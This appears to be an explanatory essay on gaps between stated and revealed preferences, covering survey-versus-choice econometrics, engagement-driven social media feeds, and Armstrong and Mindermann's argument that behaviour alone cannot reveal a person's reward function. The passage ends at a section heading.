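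Earlier methods assumed a closer link between what people say and what they do. Several papers, including *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002), limited how much the utility coefficients behind stated and actual choices could differ. Others attributed every discrepancy to people having the wrong information. Some let a change in circumstances affect actual choices only through stated ones, and some assumed that people forecast their own situation correctly on average. Méango and colleagues drop all of these restrictions. They assume instead that the same hidden traits drive a person's answers and her choices, that these traits stay fixed between the survey and the choice, and that people with different traits give different answers.

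They study the effect of poor health on work among Americans aged 50 to 65. Simply comparing people in poor health with those in better health is misleading. Of the people who reported fair or poor health in 2018, 15% were already out of work in 2016, compared with 7% of the others. In 2016 they had also said they were less likely than the others to be working two years later, whatever their health turned out to be.

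With made-up numbers, the correction works like this. Suppose 80% of all respondents are keen to work, judging by their answers, and 20% are reluctant, but people in poor health are split evenly. Among those in poor health, 20% of the keen and 50% of the reluctant are out of work, which makes 35% overall. To estimate what would happen if everyone were in poor health, the analyst applies the two rates to the whole population's mix:

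0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%.

The other nine points arise because the poor-health group has more reluctant people. The calculation requires some people in poor health for every pattern of answers, but it doesn't use the stated chances as forecasts. Everyone could overstate their chance of working by 30 points, and the result would be the same as long as the two groups still gave different answers.

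The real data come from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey. In 2016, it asked some participants how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. The 2018 wave recorded what happened. The table shows the estimated chance of being out of work in 2018.

| Method | In good health | In poor health | Difference, from unrounded figures |
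|---|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | 15.2% | 31.0% | 15.8 points |
| Stated chances | 14.3% | 38.5% | 24.2 points |
| Observed choices, adjusted for stated chances | 17.6% | 31.3% | 13.8 points |

People expected poor health to affect their work much more than it seems to have done. Respondents aged 60 to 65 exaggerated most, putting their chance of being out of work in poor health at 53.6%, against 36.2% in the observed choices. Sorting people by their answers changed the overall estimate by only two points. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias mattered more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

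That conclusion depends on the answers having captured the hidden differences. The adjustment would also have been small if the answers had missed most of these differences. At least half of the respondents gave a 100% chance of working in good health, so only the question about poor health could reveal differences among them. Méango and colleagues also prove that if a survey records only brackets such as 0–20% and 20–40%, or people round their answers, the survey adds almost nothing to observed choices unless the analyst makes further assumptions. The exception is a bracket in which everyone in the relevant state of health made the same decision.

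People reported their health in the same wave as their work, and someone who has lost a job may be more inclined to call her health poor. The adjusted estimate, from 879 people, is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points.

### When the answers and choices come from different people

Often, nobody has both survey answers and observed choices for the same people. Researchers may even collect them from different people on purpose, because answering questions about a decision can change it. If both samples come from the same population and both include data on health, the analyst can still narrow down the effect.

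In the made-up example, the analyst would now know that 35% of people in poor health are out of work and that half of people in poor health are reluctant workers, but not how many of those out of work are reluctant. If everyone out of work is reluctant, then 70% of the reluctant and none of the keen are out of work, and the estimate for the whole population is 0.2 × 70%, or 14%. If everyone out of work is keen, the estimate is 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Without the survey, the range would be much wider. If a fifth of the population were in poor health, the analyst could use observed choices only to place the figure between 7% and 87%.

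It seems odd to allow for the possibility that only the keen workers are out of work. An analyst can rule it out by assuming that people who said they were less likely to work are at least as likely to be out of work as the keen ones. The estimate is then highest when both groups are equally likely to be out of work, so the range shrinks to between 14% and 35%. Méango and colleagues derive the narrowest ranges that the data allow, with and without such assumptions.

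They then treated the retirement data as if the answers and choices had come from different people. Matching only on gender, they got a confidence region of about 4 to 23 points for the effect of poor health. That is only slightly wider than the interval from the matched data, and it still excludes zero. The region narrowed to about 11 to 21 points when they assumed that health in 2016 affected work in 2018 only through health in 2018. They advise caution about this assumption, since an earlier illness can affect someone's employment in other ways.

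### Deciding what counts as bias

All of these methods require the analyst to specify which source is biased and in what respect. Two explanations fit Survey B equally well. One is that people weigh time as they do in real life but give money too little weight, in which case μ is 0.5 and the dollar coefficient is equivalent to −0.20 instead of −0.50. The other is that they weigh money as they do in real life but give time too much weight, in which case μ is 0.2.

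The two stories lead to different forecasts. Suppose the survey also gives a coefficient of 0.50 for a new kind of seat, and there are no observed choices to check it against. To put the coefficient on the scale of real choices, the analyst divides it by μ, getting 1.0 in the first story and 2.5 in the second. With the observed price coefficient of −0.50 per dollar, the seat is worth $2 in the first story and $5 in the second.

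Méango and colleagues avoid choosing between such explanations of the survey answers, but they still treat actual choices as the standard. This is reasonable for the retirement data, because the question asked people how likely they were to be working, not what they wanted, so later events could show them wrong. If a woman of 62 expected to stop work if she fell ill, but then fell ill and kept working because she couldn't afford to stop, her forecast was bad. Her answer might still be a better guide to her preferences than her decision to keep working.

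The smoker's answers and choices differ by more than scale. In her choices at breaks, smoking is 2.2 units above abstaining, and in her survey answers it is 2.2 units below, so no positive μ can turn one into the other. A joint model can still fit both perfectly if it has a separate constant for smoking in each source, as the rail model did for each way of travelling. The pooling test wouldn't detect the problem, because it covers only the coefficients that the sources share.

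The developers then have to decide which constant the assistant should use. Morikawa and colleagues used the constants from observed choices because they wanted to predict what travellers would do. An assistant built the same way would predict the smoker's purchases well and keep ordering her cigarettes. The developers could instead treat the difference between the constants as an effect of nicotine on her purchases, put it in w, and use the constant from the survey. The assistant would then leave cigarettes off her order, and the model would fit the data equally well.

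## What people say they want from a feed and what they click

Social media companies face the same choice between words and behaviour, and they mostly go by behaviour. They record clicks, replies and viewing, which the industry calls engagement, and fill each feed with posts they expect to increase it. Yet many people seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. In experiments that got people to stay off social media, participants did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

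One explanation is that the companies want advertising money more than they want happy users, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain even if the companies put users first. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine. The host can't tell the two cases apart just from how much the guest ate.

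### Why a longer session can be a worse one

In their model, a user sees one item at a time, and two decision-makers share control of when she stops. System 2 looks ahead, while system 1 only reacts to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is what system 2 gives up, per item, by not doing something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
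- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. At first system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. Then system 2 has had enough and gets nothing more from the content, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. So if she visits,

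expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on how visits usually go. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. With q at 0.9, system 2 wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. With p at 0.5, the user then sees one unwanted item on average, which lowers her total by 1, to 4. The table shows what happens when the platform changes the feed.

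| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | System 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0.50 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.85 | 10 if she visited | 5.7 if she visited | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tested the second and third feeds would see sessions grow from 11 items to 14 in both cases. From session lengths alone, the engineer couldn't tell which change cut system 2's utility by three-quarters and which raised it by more than a third.

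If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items, where a visit is worth nothing to system 2. Any further increase makes the user quit. To the company, this looks like a long run of successes followed by the sudden loss of the user. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in people who announce that they are deleting their accounts. These people are often among the heaviest users.

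Moreishness is not always bad, because posts that grab attention may also be better. Suppose v rises steadily with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 2 when p is 1. System 2's utility then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p approaches 0.55, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 10 items to between 19 and 20, so a platform that maximises session length raises p beyond the point where System 2's utility is highest.

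Engagement can be misleading even when system 1 never takes over. With p at 0, a user on a feed with a q of 0.9 and a v of 1.5 views 10 items and gets a utility of 5. If the platform switches to blander content that takes longer to exhaust, with a q of 0.95 and a v of 1.2, she stays for 20 items but gets a utility of only 4. She makes every decision deliberately but is worse off because the platform no longer offers the better feed.

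Return visits are more informative than session length in this model, because system 2 alone decides whether to come back. Agarwal and colleagues built a recommender that uses the timing of return visits to judge whether its suggestions serve people's reflective preferences. But a user in the model returns whenever her expected utility is positive, so someone who gets a utility of 1 from a visit comes back just as someone who gets 5.5 does.

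Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is a normative assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which we can't derive from observation alone. If system 1's enjoyment counted too, the four unwanted items in the second feed might be worth something. The model also leaves out how past use can change what a person wants later, so it describes eating chips better than smoking.

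### Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 American users to measure how far engagement departs from what users want. They reported the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) and published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. At about the time of the audit, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

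Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed and showed them both sets in random order. For each tweet, participants said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered extra questions about political tweets.

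The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both feeds. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets' scores. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
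|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. But when asked, participants rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. So the algorithm can't simply have been finding the angry political posts that people would have picked for themselves. The slightly higher overall rating still suggests that engagement is a reasonable guide to what people want from a feed when the subject isn't politics.

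GPT-4 labelled the tweets' emotions and politics independently, with similar results. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and some may have tired of rating about 20 tweets each.

### Ranking by what people said

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build the feed each user seemed to want. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. Compared with the engagement feed, the new feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, fewer partisan tweets and less hostility between the political sides.

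Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues said this could reinforce echo chambers. The new feed was calmer than the engagement feed, but readers' feelings about the two political sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

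The small pool of tweets may explain some of this. The engagement algorithm had supplied about half of them, and few may have been civil posts from the other side. Users might have welcomed such posts if there had been more of them.

With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, so much of the ranking depended on how the researchers chose to break ties. They first broke ties at random. When they instead favoured less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility and no longer showed people more of their own side. This did not override users' stated preferences, since they had given the tied tweets the same rating.

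The echo chamber result fits poorly with the idea that system 1 causes people's biases. Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed fewer. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. If so, a platform that served only system 2 would still narrow people's political reading.

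### Replying to posts one dislikes

Many people reply to a post because they object to it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that such replies may have a large effect on what X (formerly Twitter) shows them.

The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A questionnaire scored participants on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The team then scored posts on the same values, according to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*. The posts came from the For You feed, where X's algorithm selects the posts, and the Following feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows.

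Posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions, but they were where people engaged with posts that went against their values. The algorithm appeared to learn disproportionately from replies.

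The company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed. He said the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. X has since given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post comes from a friend, which he claimed cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study therefore describes an older version of the feed.

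Because the study was observational, it can't show that people's replies caused the mismatch. The researchers say in an article on the South African site Stuff that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. If X had amplified the same posts for everyone, they would have clashed with many users' values even if the algorithm had learned nothing from those users' replies. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats more often engage with posts they disagree with.

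Replying angrily to a post also differs from eating a potato chip you don't want. Suppose a nurse sees a false claim about vaccines and spends ten minutes writing a careful correction. She may be acting on her deepest values and be glad afterwards, but she doesn't want 20 more false claims tomorrow. The platform has wrongly treated her reply as a request for more, even though she has no inner conflict about replying. The remedy for her is to interpret replies differently, whereas someone who can't stop scrolling might need a feed with fewer hooks or one without autoplay.

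### Choosing posts for an imaginary person

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 arrange a whole feed, whereas Milli's participants judged tweets one at a time.

The researchers began with a survey in which participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. The researchers kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news and then given that kind of content at most one coin, so the survey can't show how common the gap is among young adults.

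In an hour-long interview, each participant then chose an imaginary person to curate for: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They named the values that should guide that person's feed and arranged posts from a set of 15. Eleven of the 20 mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and five mentioned entertainment. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

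The participants' feeds were less like the engagement feed than random feeds were, by 0.67 standard deviations on a measure of how similar two rankings are. This means people tended to push down the posts that had attracted the most engagement, rather than just ignoring popularity.

These young adults, though, chose posts they thought suitable for an imaginary person, and the engagement came from a large crowd of other Facebook users. Neither ranking shows what the participants wanted for themselves, so the comparison isn't evidence of a conflict within any one person.

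Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves as the company, and one explained that the goal was to keep people on the site as long as possible. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts.

The participants' feeds contained about as balanced a mix of left- and right-leaning sources as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit. But the two studies asked for different things:

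| | Twitter audit | News curation study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 806 | 20 |
| Whose feed | Their own | An imaginary person's |
| Choice | One tweet at a time | A whole feed |
| Posts available | About 20, half picked by the engagement algorithm | 15, picked by the researchers to be varied |
| Political mix after ranking by stated preference | Fewer posts from the other side | About as balanced as the engagement feed |

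A person can sincerely believe that a young voter should hear both sides and still not want to read her opponents' posts herself. It probably also matters whether people are putting together a feed or rating single tweets. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the imaginary reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Someone rating single tweets can't ask for that mix, even though she might dislike each tweet from the other side and still want a few in her feed. The Twitter audit is better evidence of how people react to individual posts from the other side, and neither study measured how much political variety people want in their own feeds as a whole.

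### Interviewing people about their feeds

People tend to leave out a lot when they describe a whole feed for themselves. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI interviewer could help. It asked what a feed was for, then which topics belonged in it, and then what the posts should be like. One person had asked for news about "my community", and when the interviewer asked which region that was, they said northeast Ohio. Another had asked for sports news, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which sports they wanted, they said American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

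All 400 participants first wrote a short description of a feed they wanted. Half then did the interview, and the others wrote a second description with written guidance on the same points. A language model turned each description into a feed by filtering and scoring up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets people create their own feeds. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each of their two feeds and said which feed they preferred.

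| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, but the written guidance made no significant difference. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% of those in their first feeds. They might have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

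In an earlier pilot with 102 people, participants approved of 67% of the posts in their interview feeds, against 60% in the feeds based on their first descriptions. But only 40% preferred the interview feed as a whole, and 38% preferred the first one. The pilot had only about 50 people in the interview group, so it could easily have missed a real advantage. The researchers also changed the interviewer before the main study, telling it to avoid excessive detail and to have people rate how much each preference mattered to them.

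Even in the main study, 29% preferred the feed from their first, casual description. Some found the interview feed too repetitive. Popowski and colleagues' system scored each post separately, so it couldn't account for variety. If a person likes cooking posts most, a feed of 20 cooking posts can get the highest total score and still be dull. In other cases, the description from the interview included too many requirements. For one person who wanted posts about Star Wars, the extra requirements seem to have replaced some Star Wars posts with unrelated ones.

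People who had been through the interview also gave lower ratings to the posts in their first feeds than the other group did, although both groups had written those descriptions in the same way. The interview may have helped them notice what they had wanted all along, or it may have given them new standards. Popowski and colleagues think people often construct their preferences during such a conversation. Many of their participants repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them.

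People can also state their preferences with sliders instead of words. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set weights on the same 19 values that the X study used, and ranked their feeds accordingly. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could shape their feeds with the sliders. The resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), where 0 means no relation. But the effect became harder to see as people used more sliders. People recognised a feed that matched the settings 72.6% of the time with one value and 61.5% of the time with several, which was still better than chance.

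### Whether the words are the real preference

When what people say they want from a feed differs from what they click, their answers may show what they really want and their clicks may show their weaknesses. But people could also give the same answers because they want to look good or don't know what they would enjoy, or their words could make poor instructions for a ranking system.

Participants' wish to look good could seriously distort the results of the curation study, because they explained their choices to a researcher over video. Curating for an imaginary person probably made them less defensive about their own habits, but it also invited them to say what a responsible person ought to read. The wish to look good is a weaker explanation of the Twitter audit's results, because someone trying to impress the researchers would probably have claimed to want civil debate with both sides.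 Selecting tweets by participants' ratings instead removed their opponents' tweets and left the hostility towards those opponents in place.

Poor self-knowledge matters most when the question is far from the experience. A platform can infer very little about whether someone will enjoy a particular joke from their answers to a questionnaire about 19 values. The Twitter participants could see the tweet they were judging, but they still had to predict whether they would want more like it. None of these studies gave people the feed they had asked for and followed them for a few months. Someone might like the idea of a feed of careful reporting and stop reading it after a week. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that would count against the stated preference because system 2 decides whether to open the app, but in real life people also stop reading things they still wish they read.

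Good answers can look bad if they are poorly translated into a ranking. The two participants who couldn't identify reliable outlets meant what they said about trustworthiness, but they still produced a feed that resembled the engagement feed. The Star Wars fan's request was sincere too. If people ignored a feed built from their stated preferences, the platform might conclude that they had never wanted what they asked for, when the problem was in the scoring.

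These explanations are reasons to trust what people say less, but clicks are still unreliable too. Even if the nurse knows herself poorly, her reply is a bad guide to what she wants to read. A platform could ask her whether she wants more posts like the one she replied to. That is much easier than describing an ideal feed, and she is unlikely to get it badly wrong.

The Twitter users who rated their opponents' tweets poorly may also have been telling the truth. Some people would want a platform to show these users the tweets anyway, for the sake of public debate. Public debate may be a good reason to overrule the users' preference, but it isn't evidence that they secretly want something else.

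## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

A platform that treats the nurse's angry reply as a request for more has a wrong model of how her wishes turn into actions. To do better, it needs to model both that process and her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of recorded behaviour is enough to infer both.

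A person can be described as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and the planner p is whatever turns R into behaviour, including her skill, false beliefs, biases and slips. Her behaviour, p(R), is a list of what she would do in every situation. An observer sees p(R) and wants to know R.

The logit choice rule is one possible planner, so anyone who uses it to infer utilities assumes how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. Their hypothetical observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

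A person's behaviour does not determine her reward function, R. One possible planner ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces the behaviour she actually shows. Every reward function fits everything she does when paired with this planner, so R remains unknown.

### One tea drinker, four explanations

Ben's office has two flasks, one labelled tea and the other coffee. He pours himself tea every afternoon, except on days when somebody has swapped the labels, when he pours coffee. The natural explanation is that he likes tea and trusts the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann give three other explanations, which they call degenerate and which work for any behaviour at all:

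- **A planner that ignores reward.** Ben doesn't care what he drinks. His planner makes him pour tea on ordinary days and coffee on swapped days, whatever the rewards are.
- **A greedy planner.** Ben always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and his reward function gives 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. On swapped days, he wants coffee.
- **An anti-greedy planner.** Ben always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and his reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. He pours the drink he likes less.

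The table shows what each explanation implies for an assistant that wants to give Ben the drink he likes best.

| Explanation | Reward for tea and coffee, ordinary day | Reward for tea and coffee, swapped day | Best drink, ordinary day | Best drink, swapped day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes tea, trusts labels | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Ignores reward | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Either | Either |
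| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Coffee | Tea |

All four explanations predict exactly what Ben does. If he grimaces at his first sip of coffee, the greedy explanation can fit that too by assigning a reward of 1 to grimacing. This explanation resembles a crude version of revealed preference, in which people want whatever they choose. It cannot account for mistakes or manipulation, since it implies that Ben wants anything someone tricks him into buying.

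### How badly an assistant could do

An assistant that serves the wrong drink causes what researchers call regret, the gap between the best value it could have achieved under the person's reward function and the value it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for a similar problem. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible:

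max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where π is the assistant's way of acting and π′ is any way it could have acted.

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the assistant serves Ben one drink. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant serves a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An assistant that always serves tea risks this, because a reward function that puts tea at −1 and coffee at 1 also fits Ben's behaviour. If it tosses a coin to choose, its average regret is at most 1, which is half the worst possible regret, so no strategy can guarantee less.

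The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that serving tea will probably disappoint Ben. But to call the bad cases unlikely, the assistant's developers have to say which planners are likely. In the language of probability,

P(behaviour | R) = sum over planners of P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p),

and Ben's behaviour doesn't determine P(p), the probability of each planner before anyone observes him.

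### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This might seem to rule out contrived theories like the anti-greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

If a planner and a reward function fit Ben, running the planner on the reward function produces his behaviour. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs are nearly that short. The first is the behaviour program plus the instruction "do this whatever the reward". The greedy pair instead adds "give 1 to whatever this program does" and "take the highest", and the anti-greedy pair also needs a couple of minus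 signs. If Ben's behaviour took a million bits to describe and the additions for each pair took a hundred, each pair would be only about 0.01% longer than the description of the behaviour.

Reversing any pair also adds almost no complexity. If we replace R with −R, and the planner with one that responds to −R as the original did to R, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Reversing the natural explanation gives one in which Ben dislikes tea, trusts the labels and always tries to pour the drink he likes least, so an assistant that relied on it would serve him coffee every day.

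The argument is only semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the natural explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the additions and reversals above are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

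They also don't prove that the natural explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but they conjecture that it is, because a sensible account of a person must include many facts about her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each product and person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

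All this suggests that the natural explanation is long, but the shortest program for human behaviour is presumably long too. If brains contain something like a planner and a reward function, the natural explanation might be that shortest program. It could then be far more probable than the alternatives, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, so whether the natural explanation is more probable than its reverse could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter word for "highest" or "lowest".

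Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the behaviour program. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Ben ignores reward in some situations and is greedy in the rest.

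### Why asking is not enough

Asking Ben what he likes does not solve the problem, because saying "I prefer tea" is also an action and so is already part of p(R). The greedy explanation gives him a reward of 1 for saying it, and the planner that ignores reward makes him say it whatever the reward. Ben might also ask for tea to be polite because the coffee is running low, even if he prefers coffee.

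Developers could train a system to discount lies and half-truths by giving it labelled examples. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that the labels are also human statements. The developers have to trust whoever labels Ben's answers, whether that is Ben himself or his colleagues, who have biases of their own.

Seeing how someone makes a decision might reveal more about their preferences than seeing only what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a full house in a game of poker and calls Bob's bet. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both would lead her to call. An observer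 who could see whether she was judging her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could probably tell which she wanted, but would first have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### What a normative assumption adds

People often agree about what others want, even though the proof applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, for example that someone who regrets a choice did not really want what he chose.

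Developers could likewise assume that calm, informed statements are mostly accurate. Suppose someone explains the label swap to Ben, and he calmly says that he wanted tea that day. If he is right, his reward is higher for tea than for coffee on swapped days. This rules out the greedy planner, the planner that ignores reward, and the reversed version of the natural explanation. The anti-greedy explanation still fits, because it also puts tea above coffee on swapped days. If Ben says that he prefers tea on ordinary days too, that rules it out as well.

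Ben's statements can do this only because the developers have decided to believe them. The developers also have to decide what "calm", "informed" and "mostly" mean. The smoker may be calm both in the morning, when she wants to quit, and in the evening, when she wants two cigarettes. A guest who is calm and informed may still praise a meal she hated. To allow for such exceptions, the developers need some idea of when they occur, which they can't get from behaviour without a further assumption.

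In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong illustrates how much these judgements depend on context. Most people call it a bias if a shopper offers more money for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. It seems less clearly a mistake if she offers more because the seller complimented her. If the compliment and her response will also be broadcast to the world, paying extra looks perfectly rational to Armstrong. She pays more for the same product in each case, but people agree more about whether a random number should matter to her than about whether a compliment should. Bernheim and Rangel faced a similar question when they separated options from circumstances.

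Even the stamp collector who loses 30 cents may not be making a mistake. A commenter on Armstrong's essay notes that someone who trades in circles like this might enjoy making the trades. To call her irrational, an observer has to assume that people don't usually care about the trading itself.

Armstrong later proposed a procedure for choosing such assumptions and combining a person's conflicting preferences. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner or to limit the harm when their model of it is slightly wrong.

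### Learning the planner from known goals

If researchers know what someone wants in some tasks, they can learn how she pursues her goals and use that to infer what she wants in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or had time-inconsistent preferences. The researchers also made a noisy version of each type that followed the logit rule.

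In the first method, a neural network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and gave it no known rewards for the simulated people. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards. The table gives averages over 12 kinds of simulated people.

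| Assumption about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 67.0% |
| Follows the logit rule | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 85.0% to 86.4%, depending on the training method |
| Learned, with neither known rewards nor that start | −3.9% to 2.6%, depending on the training method |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, one of these two versions predicted 72% of moves on new grids, while no other method exceeded 64%. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so a developer who chose the model that best predicted behaviour would have chosen one of the worst guides to what the person wanted.

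Shah and colleagues found that learning biases improved the results, but that using a neural network worsened them by more. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the score for a perfect planner rose from about 87% to 98%. That comparison favours the exact algorithm, because a perfect planner plans as the algorithm assumes. The algorithm also scored at least 87% with every biased person who chose without noise, but only 9% with the noisy version of the perfect planner. Its average over all 12 people was 72%, well below that of either learned planner.

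Both learning methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits in different areas. Watching the smoker plan a drive to the airport may teach an observer little about how nicotine affects her shopping. The first method also needs someone to say what the person wanted in the known tasks, and the second assumes that she plans nearly perfectly. The study used only simulated people, whose true rewards the researchers knew.

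### When the planner is only slightly wrong

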